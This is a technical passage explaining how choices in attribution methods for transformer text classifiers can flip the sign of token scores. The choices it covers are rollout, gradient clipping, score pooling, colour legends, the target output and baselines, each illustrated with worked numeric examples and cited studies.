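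Attention rollout, which Abnar and Zuidema (2020) introduced in *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers*, combines the weights of all layers. It averages each layer's attention heads (the parallel copies of the attention step) into one matrix $A^{(l)}$. It then mixes this with the identity matrix *I*, because a transformer adds each position's old list of numbers to the result of the attention step, and multiplies the layers together:

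$$\hat{A}^{(l)} = 0.5\,A^{(l)} + 0.5\,I, \qquad \text{rollout} = \hat{A}^{(L)} \cdots \hat{A}^{(2)}\hat{A}^{(1)}$$

In the one-layer example, the marker gets 0.6, "superb" 0.25 and "dull" 0.15. Multiplying more matrices of this kind never produces a negative number, and the scores always sum to 1. The formula also doesn't include the class, so the same scores would explain both "positive" and "negative". According to its documentation, the rollout function in PyHealth, a software library for health data, ignores the target-class argument.

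One of Abnar and Zuidema's examples shows the effect. Their model reads "the article on NNP large systems" (NNP stands for a proper noun) and correctly predicts that the next verb is singular. Rollout gives high weights both to "article", the subject, and to "systems", a plural noun that doesn't help the model find the right answer. Rollout is more useful for showing where information travels, and *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection* (2026) still uses it that way.

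### Clipping at zero

Gradients can supply the missing sign. In the invented classifier, the gradient of the "positive" logit with respect to the attention weight is +3 for "superb" and −4 for "dull". Multiplying each gradient by its attention weight gives +1.5 and −1.2, the correct contributions.

The most widely used methods of this type then discard the second number. Chefer, Gur and Wolf (2020), in *Transformer Interpretability Beyond Attention Visualization*, objected that rollout mixes positive and negative contributions that should cancel. Their solution multiplies gradients by LRP relevance and keeps only the positive products. A simpler version, which Chefer, Gur and Wolf (2021) published in *Generic Attention-model Explainability for Interpreting Bi-Modal and Encoder-Decoder Transformers*, uses the attention weights in place of LRP:

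$$\bar{A} = \frac{1}{H}\sum_{h=1}^{H} \big(\nabla A_h \odot A_h\big)^+$$

Here *H* is the number of heads, $A_h$ holds the attention weights of head *h*, and $\nabla A_h$ holds the gradients of the target with respect to those weights. ⊙ denotes multiplication of matching entries, and the plus sign replaces every negative number with zero. For a text classifier, the method starts with $R = I$, the identity matrix, and updates $R$ to $R + \bar{A}R$ at each layer. Neither $R$ nor $\bar{A}$ ever has negative entries, so no token can get a negative score.

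The clipped products for "positive" are 1.5 for "superb" and 0 for "dull", so "dull" looks the same as a word the model ignored. Because the formula removes negative scores, a reader can't tell from their absence whether any token counted against the class.

Clipping can also turn a minus into a plus, because the method clips negative values to 0 before averaging over heads. Suppose a token's products are +0.6 in one head and −1.0 in another. Their average is −0.2, but the method averages 0.6 and 0 and gets +0.3.

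Unlike rollout, these methods compute scores for a target class, which the user can choose. If the logit for "negative" is the logit for "positive" with its sign flipped, choosing "negative" as the target gives clipped products of 0 for "superb" and 1.2 for "dull". amsterdamNLP's online demo, *attention-rollout*, makes use of this. According to its Hugging Face page, it displays gradient-weighted rollout with separate contributions towards positive and negative sentiment.

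Two papers from 2026 criticise the clipping. In *PR-XAI*, Azarkhalili, Li and Libbrecht (2026) write that two earlier methods, which combine attention with gradients and then clip, discard "potentially informative negative gradients". Their method applies PageRank, an algorithm for ranking web pages, to a network of attention links. PageRank needs non-negative link weights, so the *PR-XAI* variants that use gradients also clip them at zero.

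Cui, Fan and Chen (2026), in *Transformer Interpretability from Perspective of Attention and Gradient*, trace the standard use of clipping to a remark in the 2020 paper that the positive products resemble positive relevance. They suspect that later researchers simply inherited the choice. They tried keeping the negative gradients in a model that sorts images into 1,000 classes. On pictures with two kinds of animal, the full gradients marked the target animal as positive and the other as negative, while the clipped version often gave the second animal some positive score. On pictures with a single animal, the full gradients did badly and failed to cover the whole object. Cui and colleagues think this is because all 1,000 classes draw on the same region of the picture, so the other 999 give the gradient no clear direction.

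These results come from example images, such as a picture of a zebra and an elephant, and may not hold for text, such as a film review with both praise and complaints. Keeping the negative numbers also makes the method's signs harder to interpret than those of a single product of gradient and attention weight, because the method multiplies layers together. For example, a path with a link of −0.5 in one layer and −0.4 in the next contributes +0.2.

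### From many numbers to one per token

Gradient-based methods give each coordinate of a token's embedding its own score. Adding these scores, the usual way to get one number per token, gives a signed result, but taking their length (the square root of the sum of their squares) discards the sign.

| Scores of a token's two coordinates | Sum | Length |
|---|---|---|
| 1 and −3 | −2 | 3.16 |
| −1 and 3 | +2 | 3.16 |
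| 3 and −3 | 0 | 4.24 |

The first two tokens have opposite effects, but their score vectors have the same length. The third token looks irrelevant if you add its scores, but looks the most important of the three if you use the length of its score vector.

Scores can also be pooled within a word, because a tokenizer often splits a word into pieces. If two pieces score +0.4 and −0.5, they sum to −0.1, so the word looks almost neutral even though the model made strong use of both pieces. The sum correctly gives the word's net contribution. Adding the absolute values instead gives 0.9, which shows how much the model used the word but has no sign.

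The documentation for Transformers Interpret, a tool for explaining Hugging Face models, includes an example in which the two pieces of "Macbook" stay separate. A classifier scores a sentence about a new "Macbook" for three topics. The last column below shows the sum of the two pieces' attribution scores.

| Topic | "Mac" | "book" | "Macbook" |
|---|---|---|---|
| technology | +0.25 | −0.06 | +0.19 |
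| sports | +0.02 | +0.39 | +0.41 |
| finance | +0.02 | −0.07 | −0.05 |

For "finance", the merged word has a minus although its first piece has a plus. For "sports", nearly all the score comes from "book", which would be hard to guess from the merged word.

SHAP's text plot joins small groups of tokens that interact strongly, and it also shows a stretch of text as one block if the software never split it. In the Mel Brooks review, "Its not The Fisher King, but its not crap, either" is a single block of 13 tokens with a score of +0.977. When SHAP summarises many reviews in a bar chart, it divides a block's score equally among its tokens, so each of these 13, including "crap", gets about +0.075.

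The two charts in SHAP's text-plot documentation that summarise all tokens at once use absolute values, so they show how strongly each token affects the output but not in which direction. On SHAP's sentiment page, "but" scores +0.055 in one review and −0.114 in another. The absolute values sum to 0.169, while the signed scores average about −0.03.

### Rescaling

Many tools also rescale the scores. For "I love you, I like you", Transformers Interpret gives "love" +0.78 and the comma −0.02. The squares of the scores in this list add up to 1, as they do in the documentation's list for "fear" in a different example. So the tool divides each list by its Euclidean norm, the square root of the sum of the squared scores. Dividing by a positive number doesn't change the signs, but the scores no longer add up to the change in the output, and a 0.78 in one sentence may represent a larger or smaller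 effect than a 0.78 in another.

Rescaling the scores to run from 0 to 1 removes their signs. The code of amsterdamNLP's demo on Hugging Face contains a function that does this by subtracting the lowest value and dividing by the range. Applied to −1.2 for "dull", 0 for the marker and +1.5 for "superb", it would return 0, 0.44 and 1. "Dull", which counted against the class, would appear to have no effect, and the marker would appear to have a moderate effect when it had none.

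### Red, green and blue

| Tool | Positive scores | Negative scores |
|---|---|---|
| Captum | green | red |
| SHAP | red | blue |
| Argilla | blue | red |
| CaptumTextVisualiser | red | blue |

Red can mean either sign, depending on the tool. According to caiivs's documentation, the last tool draws a bar chart of token scores and replaces Captum's own text display. Despite its name, it uses red for the opposite sign. for-sight-ai's *Visualizations*, a page for the Interpreto library, lists red as the default for positive contributions, but users can choose other colours.

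The shade also depends on the tool. According to its source code, Captum treats any score above 1 as 1 and any score below −1 as −1, so −1.5 and −4 get the same shade. Scores between −0.025 and +0.02 come out white. In another example from Transformers Interpret, the tokenizer splits the end of a population figure into two pieces that score +0.019 and −0.024, and both would appear white. A score of −1 also gets a slightly paler shade than +1, which makes negative words a little less conspicuous.

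The labels "Negative", "Neutral" and "Positive" in Captum's legend refer to the sign of the score for the class the user chose to explain. In a sentiment task, a reader could easily mistake them for the sentiment of the words. Captum prints the chosen class under "Attribution Label", next to the "Predicted Label", and the two can differ. The change log of amsterdamNLP's demo records a change that makes integrated gradients always explain the positive class. In such a display, if the model labels a review negative, the green words count against that prediction.

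### Same sentence, different class

SHAP's sentiment page shows attribution scores for a mixed review of a science-fiction series, with "positive" as the target class. "Good" scores +1.422 and is red, while "cheap cardboard sets" scores −0.609 and is blue. The model's two outputs are equal and opposite, +2.50 for "positive" and −2.50 for "negative". If the user selected "negative" instead, "good" would turn blue with −1.422 and "cheap cardboard sets" would turn red with +0.609. The complaint's plus sign would be correct, because the complaint raises the score for "negative".

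With more classes, there is no single opposite to switch to. Transformers Interpret scores one text for seven emotions. The writer liked much of a film but found parts of it frightening and gross, and the writer's parents hated it. These are the scores of four words for five of the emotions:

| Target | "liked" | "frightening" | "gross" | "hated" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| anger | −0.10 | −0.41 | −0.10 | +0.85 |
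| disgust | +0.03 | −0.81 | +0.24 | +0.51 |
| fear | +0.02 | +0.95 | −0.11 | −0.24 |
| joy | +0.53 | −0.22 | −0.01 | −0.50 |
| neutral | +0.03 | −0.30 | −0.05 | −0.94 |

In Captum's colours, "hated" would be deep green for anger and deep red for neutral. "Frightening" has a large minus for disgust but belongs to a different unpleasant emotion, so the minus doesn't mean the word is pleasant.

Some models have only one output, so there is no second class to select. For these, Transformers Interpret has an option called `flip_sign`, which reverses the signs of the scores without changing the model's output. In its example, a model rates how well a sentence giving Berlin's population answers the question "How many people live in Berlin?" By default, a plus means a token pushes the rating towards 1. "Berlin" in the question scores +0.37 and "live" scores −0.49. With `flip_sign=True`, a plus means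 a token pushes the rating towards 0, and the scores become −0.37 and +0.49.

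## Which output is being explained: logit, probability or difference between classes

A hypothetical news classifier sorts articles into business, technology and sport. For a report on a company takeover, its logits for the three classes are 3, 1 and 0 without the word "software", and 3.5, 3 and 0 with it. The model predicts business both times. The table gives the removal effect of "software" for six targets that an explanation of this prediction could use. The log-odds are the logarithm of *p*/(1 − *p*), where *p* is the probability of business, so they compare business with the other two classes combined.

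| Target | Without "software" | With "software" | Removal effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logit of business | 3 | 3.5 | +0.5 |
| Probability of business | 0.844 | 0.611 | −0.233 |
| Logarithm of that probability | −0.170 | −0.493 | −0.323 |
| Log-odds of business | 1.69 | 0.45 | −1.24 |
| Logit of business minus logit of technology | 2 | 0.5 | −1.5 |
| Logit of business minus logit of sport | 3 | 3.5 | +0.5 |

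"Software" has a plus in two rows and a minus in four, and every number is correct. The word makes the article look slightly more like business news and much more like technology news, so business gains on sport but loses probability to technology. A word could also lower the logit of business and raise its probability. If it moved the logits from (3, 1, 0) to (2.5, −1, 0), the probability of business would rise from 0.844 to 0.899.

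### When a class's logit rises and its probability falls

Cai, Ardoin and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Explanation Evaluation under the Retraining Scheme*, call an input like "software" a weak positive contributor. They examine why explanations of image classifiers sometimes give negative scores to parts of the object that the label names, and prove that this can happen even when the explanation has no fault.

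Let $o_k$ be the logit of class *k* without the token, and $\xi_k$ the amount by which the token changes it. The token is a weak positive contributor to class *y* if

$$1 < e^{\xi_y} < \sum_{k\neq y} w_k\,e^{\xi_k}, \qquad w_k = \frac{e^{o_k}}{\sum_{j\neq y} e^{o_j}}$$

The first inequality means that the token raises the logit of *y*. The second means that it raises the rivals' logits more, on a weighted average of the exponentials, where each rival's weight is its share of the probability not assigned to *y*. By the theorem, such a token lowers the probability of *y*.

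The proof is easiest to follow with odds. Without the token, the odds of *y* against all other classes are $e^{o_y}$ divided by the sum of $e^{o_k}$ over those classes. Adding the token multiplies the numerator by $e^{\xi_y}$ and each term in the denominator by its own $e^{\xi_k}$, so the whole denominator is multiplied by the weighted average of the $e^{\xi_k}$. If the numerator's factor is smaller than the denominator's, the odds fall, and so does the probability, which equals the odds divided by one plus the odds.

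In the example, technology has a weight of 0.731 and sport 0.269. The factor for business is $e^{0.5}$ = 1.65, and the rivals' average is 0.731 × 7.39 + 0.269 × 1 = 5.67, so the condition holds. The odds of business are multiplied by 1.65/5.67 = 0.29 and drop from 5.40 to 1.57, which corresponds to the fall in probability from 0.844 to 0.611.

The weights must come from the text without the token, as they do in Cai and colleagues' proof. With weights from the full text, the average factor would be 7.09. A word that raised the business logit by 1.8 instead of 0.5, a factor of e^1.8 = 6.05, would then seem to lower the probability of business, but it would actually raise it slightly, to 0.852.

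The theorem is about removal effects and assumes one can remove a token perfectly. It doesn't directly cover methods that average over many partial texts.

### What softmax cancels

Adding the same amount *g* to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged, because it multiplies the top and bottom of the softmax formula by $e^g$. This holds even if *g* differs from one input to the next. Suppose a second news classifier is identical to the first, except that it subtracts 1 from all three logits whenever "software" is present. Its logits for the full article are 2.5, 2 and −1. It gives every article the same probabilities as the first classifier, but the score of "software" for the business logit is −0.5 instead of +0.5. The other five rows of the table don't change.

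By choosing *g*, one could give any token any score for a single logit without changing any prediction. This applies to removal, integrated gradients and Shapley values, because under each method a token's score for the sum of two functions is the sum of its scores for each function.

Wang and Wang (2022), in *Why Not Other Classes?*, argue that raising a feature's weight by the same amount for every class in a linear model changes the logits but not the probabilities. Srinivas and Fleuret (2020), in *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability*, extend the argument to any network and conclude that individual logits are "meaningless on their own". This could matter in practice because two training runs could produce models with the same probabilities but different logit scores, as Lerma and Lucas (2023) point out in *Pre or Post-Softmax Scores in Gradient-based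 Attribution Methods, What is Best?*. One model could then appear to rely mostly on one input, and the other mostly on another.

Training does little to prevent this. *Understanding Invariance via Feedforward Inversion of Discriminatively Trained Classifiers* (2021) notes that a classifier is under no pressure to connect the common shift of its logits with anything in the input. The usual training loss is minus the logarithm of the true class's probability, and Lerma and Lucas derive its slope with respect to each logit:

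$$\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial z_c} = p_c - t_c$$

where $t_c$ is 1 for the true class and 0 for the rest. These slopes sum to zero over the classes. It follows that plain gradient descent never changes the sum of the classification head's weights over the classes, which stays at its random starting value. The common part of the logits therefore depends partly on the seed.

However, logit scores are not arbitrary in practice. Srinivas and Fleuret ask why the logit gradients of ordinary image classifiers highlight sensible features if nothing forces them to. They argue that a logit can act as a measure of how typical an input is of its class. When they trained image models so that this measure matched the real data more closely, the gradients became clearer, and when they made the match worse, the gradients deteriorated. If this explanation is right, a phrase common in all news writing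 could have a positive score for business because it makes the text more typical of business news. The phrase would be just as typical of sport, so its score would not help to explain why the model chose business.

The common part can also be small. For example, the two logits for "I hate this so much!" average only 0.41 and differ by about 7.5. If the common part stays that small from text to text, it can reverse the sign of only small scores.

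### Why this class and not that one

A contrastive explanation takes the difference between two logits as its target, so any common shift cancels. Yin and Neubig (2022), in *Interpreting Language Models with Contrastive Explanations*, adapted three methods in this way. For removal, the score of token *i* for target class *t* against rival *r* is

$$\phi_i = \big[z_t(x) - z_t(x_{\setminus i})\big] - \big[z_r(x) - z_r(x_{\setminus i})\big]$$

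which is the token's removal effect on the target minus its removal effect on the rival. For gradient times input, the software takes the gradient of $z_t - z_r$ instead of $z_t$.

In their main example, the language model GPT-2 continues "Can you stop the dog from" with "barking". Ordinary explanations usually give the highest score to the last word before the prediction, here "from", which explains why a verb ending in "-ing" follows but not why that verb is "barking". The word that counts in favour of "barking" is "dog" when the alternative is "crying", and "stop" when it is "walking".

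Yin and Neubig tested sentences in which grammar determines which earlier word is relevant to the model's choice. In "Many teenagers were helping themselves", for example, "teenagers" rules out "herself". Across 12 types of sentence and two language models, contrastive scores generally matched the relevant words better than ordinary scores, which sometimes did no better than random numbers. In a separate experiment, contrastive explanations helped people predict which of two words the model would choose.

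The most direct evidence about signs comes from Wang and Wang's work on images. They used Grad-CAM, which scores regions of a picture by combining a network's internal features with their gradients, but kept the negative scores that the usual version removes. They took bird photographs on which the model gave its second choice a probability above 0.1, blurred either the negative or the positive regions for that class, and measured its average share of the top two classes' combined probability. If the signs are right, this share should rise when only the positive regions are kept and fall when only the negative ones are. Eriksson, Israelsson and Kallhauge (2025), in *Reproducibility review of "Why Not Other Classes?"*, repeated the test with their own code.

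| Experiment | Target | Whole picture | Positive regions only | Negative regions only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and Wang | Single logit | 0.290 | 0.406 | 0.418 |
| Wang and Wang | Contrast with other classes | 0.290 | 0.776 | 0.137 |
| Eriksson and colleagues | Single logit | 0.288 | 0.461 | 0.402 |
| Eriksson and colleagues | Contrast with other classes | 0.288 | 0.759 | 0.199 |

With a single logit as the target, keeping only the "negative" regions increased the class's share in both experiments. With the contrastive target, the signs predicted the direction correctly. A second test moved each pixel slightly in the direction of its score's sign. Using ordinary logit gradients mainly raised the target class's logit, while using contrasts focused on the strongest rivals raised its probability and the model's accuracy. Eriksson and colleagues also confirmed this. Both tests measure how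 well one class does against others, so they favour a method that explains that comparison. They don't show that the logit scores describe the logit incorrectly.

### Choosing the rival

A contrastive explanation depends on which other class is used for comparison. "Software" scores −1.5 when explaining why the article is classified as business rather than technology, but +0.5 when explaining why it is business rather than sport. *Contrastive Explanations for Model Interpretability* (2021) gives a similar example with a short biography, where the reasons for classifying someone as a dentist rather than an accountant differ from the reasons for dentist rather than surgeon.

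Wang and Wang compare three ways of dealing with several rivals:

- Max contrast uses only the rival with the highest logit. For "software" this gives 0.5 − 2 = −1.5.
- Mean contrast subtracts the average score over all rivals, which gives 0.5 − 1 = −0.5.
- Weighted contrast weights each rival by its share of the remaining probability. With the word in place, technology has 95% of that share, so the score is about −1.41.

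Max contrast ignores the third class, and its scores for the top two classes are equal in size and opposite in sign. Mean contrast includes every other class, even irrelevant ones. On the bird images, it averaged over 199 other classes, most of them irrelevant, and gave almost the same result as the plain logit.

Weighted contrast turns out to be a familiar quantity. The slope of a class's probability is

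$$\frac{\partial p_t}{\partial x} = p_t(1-p_t)\left[\frac{\partial z_t}{\partial x} - \sum_{s\neq t}\alpha_s\frac{\partial z_s}{\partial x}\right], \qquad \alpha_s = \frac{p_s}{1-p_t}$$

and the expression in brackets is the weighted contrast. Taking the gradient of the probability therefore gives the same signs as comparing the class with all its rivals at once, and needs no special software. *CAMs as Shapley Value-based Explainers* (2025) derives the same relation for Grad-CAM. The weights are those in Cai and colleagues' theorem, except that they come from the full text, since a gradient describes small changes around it.

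*Explaining a probabilistic prediction on the simplex with Shapley compositions* (2024) gives each input a vector instead of a single number, which avoids having to choose a rival class. With three classes, the vectors lie in a plane and add up to the path from an average prediction to the actual one. Similarly, one could describe the removal effect of "software" by how much it changes each logit relative to the average change: −0.33 for business, +1.17 for technology and −0.83 for sport. Any pairwise contrast is the difference between two of these numbers, so business against technology is −0.33 − 1.17 = −1.5. The drawback is that the word no longer has a single sign.

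It is less clear how much the choice matters in real text models. Eberle, Chalkidis and colleagues (*Rather a Nurse than a Physician*, 2023) fine-tuned three kinds of transformer on four text-classification datasets and found that contrastive and ordinary explanations agreed closely. Both matched human annotators' choices of important words equally well. One likely reason is that a classifier with few classes often raises one logit while lowering another, so the two targets give similar scores. Yin and Neubig had argued that the case for contrastive explanations is stronger for language models, which choose among tens of thousands of tokens.

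Changing the rival output in a contrastive attribution doesn't always change the scores much. *Contrastive Attribution in the Wild* tried three other plausible rivals in each of 12 cases where a language model had made a mistake. On average, 7.51 of the ten tokens with the highest positive scores stayed the same. But the check covered only the top positive tokens, so it doesn't show whether negative scores were as stable.

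### When the model is almost certain

Probabilities close to 0 or 1 respond weakly to changes in the input. *Can the Confidence and Decisions of System 1 Models Be Trusted?* (2026) illustrates this with two cues that support the same prediction. Removing one cue lowers the log-odds from 4.5 to 2.8, but the probability only from 0.989 to 0.943. The paper therefore applies KernelSHAP to the log-odds of the predicted class, a standard option in the SHAP library. With more than two classes, these log-odds compare the predicted class with all the others together, as in the fourth row of the table for "software".

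For a single removal or a gradient, attribution scores for the log-odds, the probability and the log-probability always have the same sign, because all three quantities rise and fall together, but the scores differ in size. The slope of the log-odds is the weighted contrast. The slope of the log-probability is 1 − *p* times as large, and the slope of the probability is *p*(1 − *p*) times as large, which is a factor of about 0.011 when *p* is 0.989.

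The scores are still an incomplete description after switching to log-odds. In the same paper's test on sentence pairs, KernelSHAP's additive model explained a median of 33% of the variation in log-odds over shortened texts, and 3% of the variation in probabilities. The two percentages refer to different targets, so they don't show which is better.

Lerma and Lucas generally prefer probabilities, since training adjusts those, but they make an exception for methods whose gradients vanish when the model is confident. Integrated gradients (IG) is less affected because its path also passes through inputs the model is unsure about. Lerma and Lucas add that IG on logits breaks the principle that two models with the same outputs should get the same explanation, which is true if "outputs" means probabilities. However, *A Backdoor-based Explainable AI Benchmark for High Fidelity Evaluation of Attributions*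 (2024) found that IG and similar methods performed better on logits in tests with images.

Many users may not know which output their scores explain. Wang and Wang point out that IG's inventors designed it for probabilities, but that people often apply it to logits because PyTorch classifiers usually end before the softmax. *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) requires all compared methods to explain the same output, since otherwise a disagreement could come from a difference in outputs rather than in methods.

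### Models with two classes

In a two-class model, each class has only one alternative. Some of these models have a single output *d*, and the probability of the positive class is $1/(1 + e^{-d})$. Others have two logits, and the same formula applies with $d = z_1 - z_2$. Explaining only one of the two logits can mislead. If a word raises the "positive" logit by 0.5 and the "negative" logit by 1, it gets a plus sign for the "positive" logit even though it makes the positive class less likely.

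The probability rises whenever *d* rises. A token's removal effect therefore has the same sign for both targets, and so does gradient times input. But this does not carry over to methods that average the token's effect over several inputs. Suppose an invented film-review classifier gives these outputs:

| Text | *d* | Probability of "positive" |
|---|---|---|
| (empty) | 0 | 0.500 |
| "okay" | 1 | 0.731 |
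| "brilliant" | 6 | 0.998 |
| "okay brilliant" | 4 | 0.982 |

Adding "okay" raises *d* by 1 when it is on its own and lowers *d* by 2 when "brilliant" is present, so its Shapley value for *d* is the average, −0.5. The probability rises by 0.231 in the first case but falls by only 0.016 in the second, because it is already close to 1 when "brilliant" is present. The Shapley value for the probability is therefore +0.108. If *d* varies as $a + 6b - 3ab$ between these texts, where $a$ and $b$ go from 0 to 1 as "okay" and "brilliant" are added, integrated gradients gives "okay" −0.5 for *d* and about +0.016 for the probability. Both methods give "okay" a negative score for *d* and a positive score for the probability, even though adding the word moves *d* and the probability in the same direction in each case.

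When attribution scores are averaged over several baselines, their total can be negative for log-odds but positive for probability. *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models* (2026) notes that the log-odds of an average probability need not equal the average of the log-odds, and gives the example of log-odds of 0 and 4 with equal chances. Their average is 2. The corresponding probabilities are 0.5 and 0.982, which average 0.741. An input with log-odds of 1.5 has a probability of 0.818, so it is below average in log-odds and above average in probability. If the cases with log-odds of 0 and 4 are the baselines, completeness makes the input's scores sum to −0.5 for log-odds and +0.077 for probability.

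The scale can also change which inputs look most important. *Explaining a Series of Models by Propagating Shapley Values* (2021) found that features ranked differently for log-odds than for probabilities, and attributed this to the nonlinear relation between the two.

### LRP and negative logits

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) can also reverse signs. Suppose two tokens contribute +2 and −5 to a logit, making it −3. LRP normally starts from the logit itself and gives each token its share of −3. The first gets (2/−3) × (−3) = +2 and the second (−5/−3) × (−3) = −5, so the scores equal the contributions.

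Some implementations start from a fixed relevance of +1 instead. The shares are then 2/−3 = −0.67 and −5/−3 = +1.67. The scores still sum to the starting value, but the token that raised the logit now has a negative score and the one that lowered it has a positive score. LRP's rule divides by totals, so changing the sign of the starting relevance flips the sign of every score without changing their relative strengths, as Nam and Lee (2022) describe in *Gradient Hedging for Intensively Exploring Salient Interpretation beyond Neuron Activation*.

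This is most likely to matter when someone explains a class that the model did not predict, such as "positive" for "I hate this so much!", which has a logit of −3.35. It can also affect the predicted class if all the logits are negative, and adding the same constant to every logit can make them so without changing the predictions. The predicted class's logit minus any rival's is always positive, so starting from +1 is safe when that difference is the target. If the target is a single negative logit, multiplying the scores by that logit restores the right signs.

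LRP implemented as a modified gradient times input does not have this problem, even though the software sets the initial gradient to 1. That 1 is the derivative of the logit with respect to itself, so multiplying the resulting gradient by the input gives scores that are shares of the logit.

### The predicted class or the true label

When a classifier is wrong, the predicted class and the true label are different targets. Suppose the takeover report really belongs under technology. "Software" lowers the probability of the predicted class, business, by 0.233, but raises the probability of technology from 0.114 to 0.371. The word's negative score for business means that deleting it would make the error worse. In a two-class model, if the target is the probability or the logit difference, choosing the true label instead of the predicted class reverses every sign on a misclassified text.

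Explaining the true label's probability is closely related to explaining the error. Lerma and Lucas show that the slope of the training loss is

$$\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial x} = -\frac{1}{p_y}\frac{\partial p_y}{\partial x}$$

where *y* is the true label. An input with a positive gradient for this probability therefore reduces the loss. The gradient of the true label's logit is not enough to work this out, because the loss also depends on the other logits.

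In one of Wang and Wang's examples, the model mistook a photograph of a black-footed albatross for a northern fulmar, giving the two classes probabilities of 0.221 and 0.731. Blurring the regions scored as evidence against the albatross should have raised its probability. When the regions were chosen using scores for the albatross logit, blurring them lowered the probability to below 0.05, because both classes relied on much the same parts of the bird. When they were chosen using weighted contrast, the probability rose to 0.835.

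Someone investigating an error can also explain the wrong answer's logit minus the right answer's logit, as *Contrastive Attribution in the Wild* does for language models. In one of its cases, a user forbids commas, but the model writes one where "and" would have followed the instruction. The word "commas" in the instruction should have a negative score because it is a reason to prefer "and". Its score was not negative in a model with 0.6 billion parameters, which suggests that the model gave the instruction too little weight. The score was clearly negative in a related model with 4 billion parameters.

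## Which input it is compared with: baselines and missing tokens

Sarpong and Commey list the baseline among the choices behind an attribution score, as the answer to "Compared to what?" In a linear model, an input of 2 with a weight of 1 scores +2 against a baseline of 0 and −1 against a baseline of 3. The score for "but" in "slow but great" also changed sign with the baseline.

A word in a transformer's input can also score positive against one baseline and negative against another. Chen and Guo (2026), in *Shapley in Context*, explain the output of FinBERT, a transformer for financial text, which they convert to a sentiment rating between −1 and 1. They compute Shapley values against a plain sentence they wrote, "The company reported financial statement for this year", which has a rating of −0.04. A sentence about "strong" quarterly earnings gets 0.94, and the same sentence with "stable"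 instead of "strong" gets 0.87. "Stable" scores +0.57 against the plain sentence, which has no word in that position. If the baseline were the sentence with "strong", only that word would differ, so by completeness "stable" would score the whole difference, 0.87 − 0.94 = −0.07.

Chen and Guo also prove that a word's Shapley value can't be negative if replacing the baseline word with the actual word never lowers the output, whatever the other words are. This is because the Shapley value is an average of the effects of such replacements. The guarantee holds only for that baseline word.

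In integrated gradients (IG), the baseline affects the sign in two ways. *Guidelines For The Choice Of The Baseline in XAI Attribution Methods* (2025) splits the score into the distance from baseline to input and the gradients that accumulate along the path. A new baseline changes the distance, and usually the gradients too because the path is different. The sign can flip even when the gradients are constant. Suppose a token has the embedding (1, 1) and the gradients are 2 and −1. Its score is 1 × 2 + 1 × (−1) = +1 against a zero vector, but −0.5 × 2 + 0.5 × (−1) = −1.5 against a mask token with the embedding (1.5, 0.5).

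### What completeness forces

Suppose the baseline text gets a probability of 0.9 for a class and the actual text gets 0.8. The model confidently predicts the class for the actual text, but the scores must sum to −0.1, so at least one token must have a negative score, and all of them could. These negative scores may be due more to the baseline than to the tokens.

This can happen with real models. *Unlearning-based Neural Interpretations* (Choi, Duplessis and Belongie, 2024) notes that image classifiers trained on altered pictures can be at least as confident about a blurred or slightly noisy baseline as about the original. The opposite can happen in text. In SHAP's explanation of the Mel Brooks review, the logit for "positive" was −2.17 with all the text hidden, so a review with a logit of −1 would get scores that sum to +1.17.

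Raising the baseline's output by δ lowers the average score in a text of *n* tokens by δ/*n*. For example, if a 20-token text has a logit difference of 3, its average score is +0.15 against a baseline with a logit difference of 0, and −0.05 against a baseline with a logit difference of 4. If every token's score falls by the same 0.2, all scores between 0 and +0.2 turn negative.

Sundararajan and colleagues recommend checking that the model's output on the baseline is close to zero, so that the scores describe the input alone. That works for a model with 1,000 classes, which can give all of them a low probability. With two classes, the probabilities sum to 1, so a baseline that gets almost no probability for "positive" gets a probability close to 1 for "negative". For a two-class model, a logit difference of zero is a more natural neutral point, since it gives each class a probability of 0.5.

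Even then, a replacement token that is neutral in a text containing only that token may not be neutral in the middle of a real sentence. Removal effects and Shapley values depend on its effect there.

### What can stand for a missing word

A photograph can be turned black, but text has no obvious equivalent. Researchers have tried many replacements:

| Replacement | What it treats as neutral | Possible problem |
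|---|---|---|
| Zero vector | An embedding of length zero | No word has this embedding |
| Padding token | The filler that brings short texts to a common length | Models normally ignore it, so they may not have learned to interpret it |
| Mask token | A word that the model has to guess | The classifier may not have seen it since its first stage of training |
| Unknown-word token | A word outside the vocabulary | It still indicates that a word is there |
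| Average embedding | The middle of the vocabulary | It may not resemble any word |
| Deletion | A shorter text | Grammar and word positions change |
| Hiding the token from attention | A position that no other token can attend to | Most classifiers didn't train with gaps inside a text |
| Words from a language model | A likely word for this context | A likely word may express an opinion |

*Will You Find These Shortcuts?* (2021) lists the zero vector, the average embedding, and the unknown-word and mask tokens as possible baselines for integrated gradients. The amsterdamNLP demo on Hugging Face uses the unknown-word and padding tokens, which its page describes as popular choices.

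Sundararajan and colleagues favour the zero vector as the baseline for text. They argue that training tends to give unimportant words short embeddings, so a zero-length embedding is the extreme case of an unimportant word, though they acknowledge that it isn't a valid input. But when IG showed no clear pattern in an experiment in *How do Decisions Emerge across Layers in Neural Models?* (2020), the researchers suspected that a zero baseline doesn't suit word embeddings.

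The case for using the mask token as a baseline is that BERT and similar models first train by filling in masked words, so the token has stood for words of every kind. *Sequential Integrated Gradients* (2023) contrasts it with the padding token, whose untrained embedding could happen to lie close to a word with a specific meaning. Models that generate text from left to right usually have no mask token. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) argues that these models have no trained baseline, since they never learned to treat zero vectors or padding as missing information. However, the model in that paper was trained on masked text, so its IG scores use the mask token.

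Seldon's *Integrated gradients for transformers models*, a software tutorial, builds its baseline by replacing ordinary words with padding, which it calls "a neutral token", but keeps the start and end markers. These markers score exactly 0 because they are the same in the baseline and the input. So do any unknown-word tokens already in the review. A score of 0 here doesn't mean that the model ignored the token.

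Nelson (2026), in *Beyond Attention*, examines a transformer that diagnoses bowel disease from gut bacteria. Each token's embedding is the sum of a species embedding and an abundance embedding. Nelson's baseline keeps the species and sets its abundance to zero, so a negative score means that the observed amount, compared with none, favours "healthy". The species embedding is the same in the input and the baseline, so it always scores 0, even though the model uses it.

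### Replacements are not neutral to the model

Sinha Roy and Kundu (2024), in *Uniform Discretized Integrated Gradients*, measured a model's output on texts that consisted entirely of mask tokens or entirely of padding:

| Text made of | 1 token | 10 tokens | 25 tokens | 50 tokens | 100 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
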